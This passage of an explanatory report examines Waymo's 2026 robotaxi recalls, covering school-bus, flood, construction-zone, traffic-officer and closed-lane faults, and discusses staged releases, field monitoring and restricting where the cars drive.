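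Staged release limits the damage from undetected faults, because only part of the fleet has the new version at first, but it is less good at detecting rare faults. With the August software on the whole fleet, Waymo received about 1.6 citations a week. With the same software on a tenth of the fleet, it could expect 0.16 a week, so a one-week trial would have had about an 85% chance of producing none. Waymo did release the August software gradually, but many schools were only just reopening at the time, and the first known event came after the broad deployment.

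Field monitoring can make such a trial more sensitive if it counts events that could lead to violations as well as the violations themselves. Waymo could log every time the software registers a car as blocking a school bus with active signals, even if the car doesn't move. These events should be much more common than citations. Engineers can also run a new version of the software in the background while the old version drives, and record when the new one would have moved off.

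### Four more recalls in 2026

The school bus fault was mainly in which rule the software put first. Waymo's four recalls in 2026 involved a mix of problems, and in three of them the company first restricted where the cars could drive.

| Recall | What went wrong | First response | Software correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May) | The car detected the water but only slowed down | Limits on place and weather | In development when Waymo filed |
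| Freeway construction zones (June) | Cars missed the closure or gave other hazards priority | Limits on freeway driving | Installed in June |
| Manual traffic control (November) | A car responded wrongly after losing sight of an officer | Software update | Completed on 6 November |
| Closed freeway lanes (November) | Cars entered closed lanes and kept going | No freeway driving | None by the end of November |

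In the flood case, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a 40 mph road on 20 April detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The car had recognised the danger, so the fault seems to have been in the requirement for how to respond. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep the fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

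Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars in construction zones failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo attributes these seven events to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both.

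The manual traffic control recall followed a collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the problem as cars failing to stay stopped for police. If so, the software probably dropped a valid instruction when it could no longer detect the officer, much as Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions.

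### Restricting where the cars drive

Narrowing the operational design domain is the fastest remedy because engineers do not have to understand the fault first. Waymo did this within hours for floods, while the school bus hotfix took eight weeks from the first known event. Narrowing the domain also avoids the risk that a hurried correction causes a regression.

Waymo has not always chosen to pause service. Austin's school district demanded that it stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had fixed the software. Waymo "refused to cease operations", a district official wrote, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo did not comment on this to CBS. The pause would have kept its cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and the district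 demanded it three days after the hotfix was complete. But the 1 December incident suggests that a pause until someone had confirmed that the hotfix worked would have been justified.

Waymo lifted its restrictions on freeway driving too early at least once. After the Phoenix events, it limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. After the cars returned to the freeways, seven of them drove into the Bay Area construction site. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one.

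Rivers reports that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. California barred them from its freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents. Waymo calls the circumstances unusual, so they may differ from those it corrected in June, but for road workers the result is still a car in a closed lane. There were 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Without freeway mileage, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the June software reduced the risk, but there is little sign that it solved the problem.

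Waymo will find it hard to show that the next correction works while its cars stay off the freeway. There were almost two incidents a week in the autumn, so Waymo would need about 16 weeks of equally heavy freeway driving without an incident to demonstrate a tenfold improvement. Until the cars return, it has to rely on simulation, closed tracks and perhaps trips with a safety driver.
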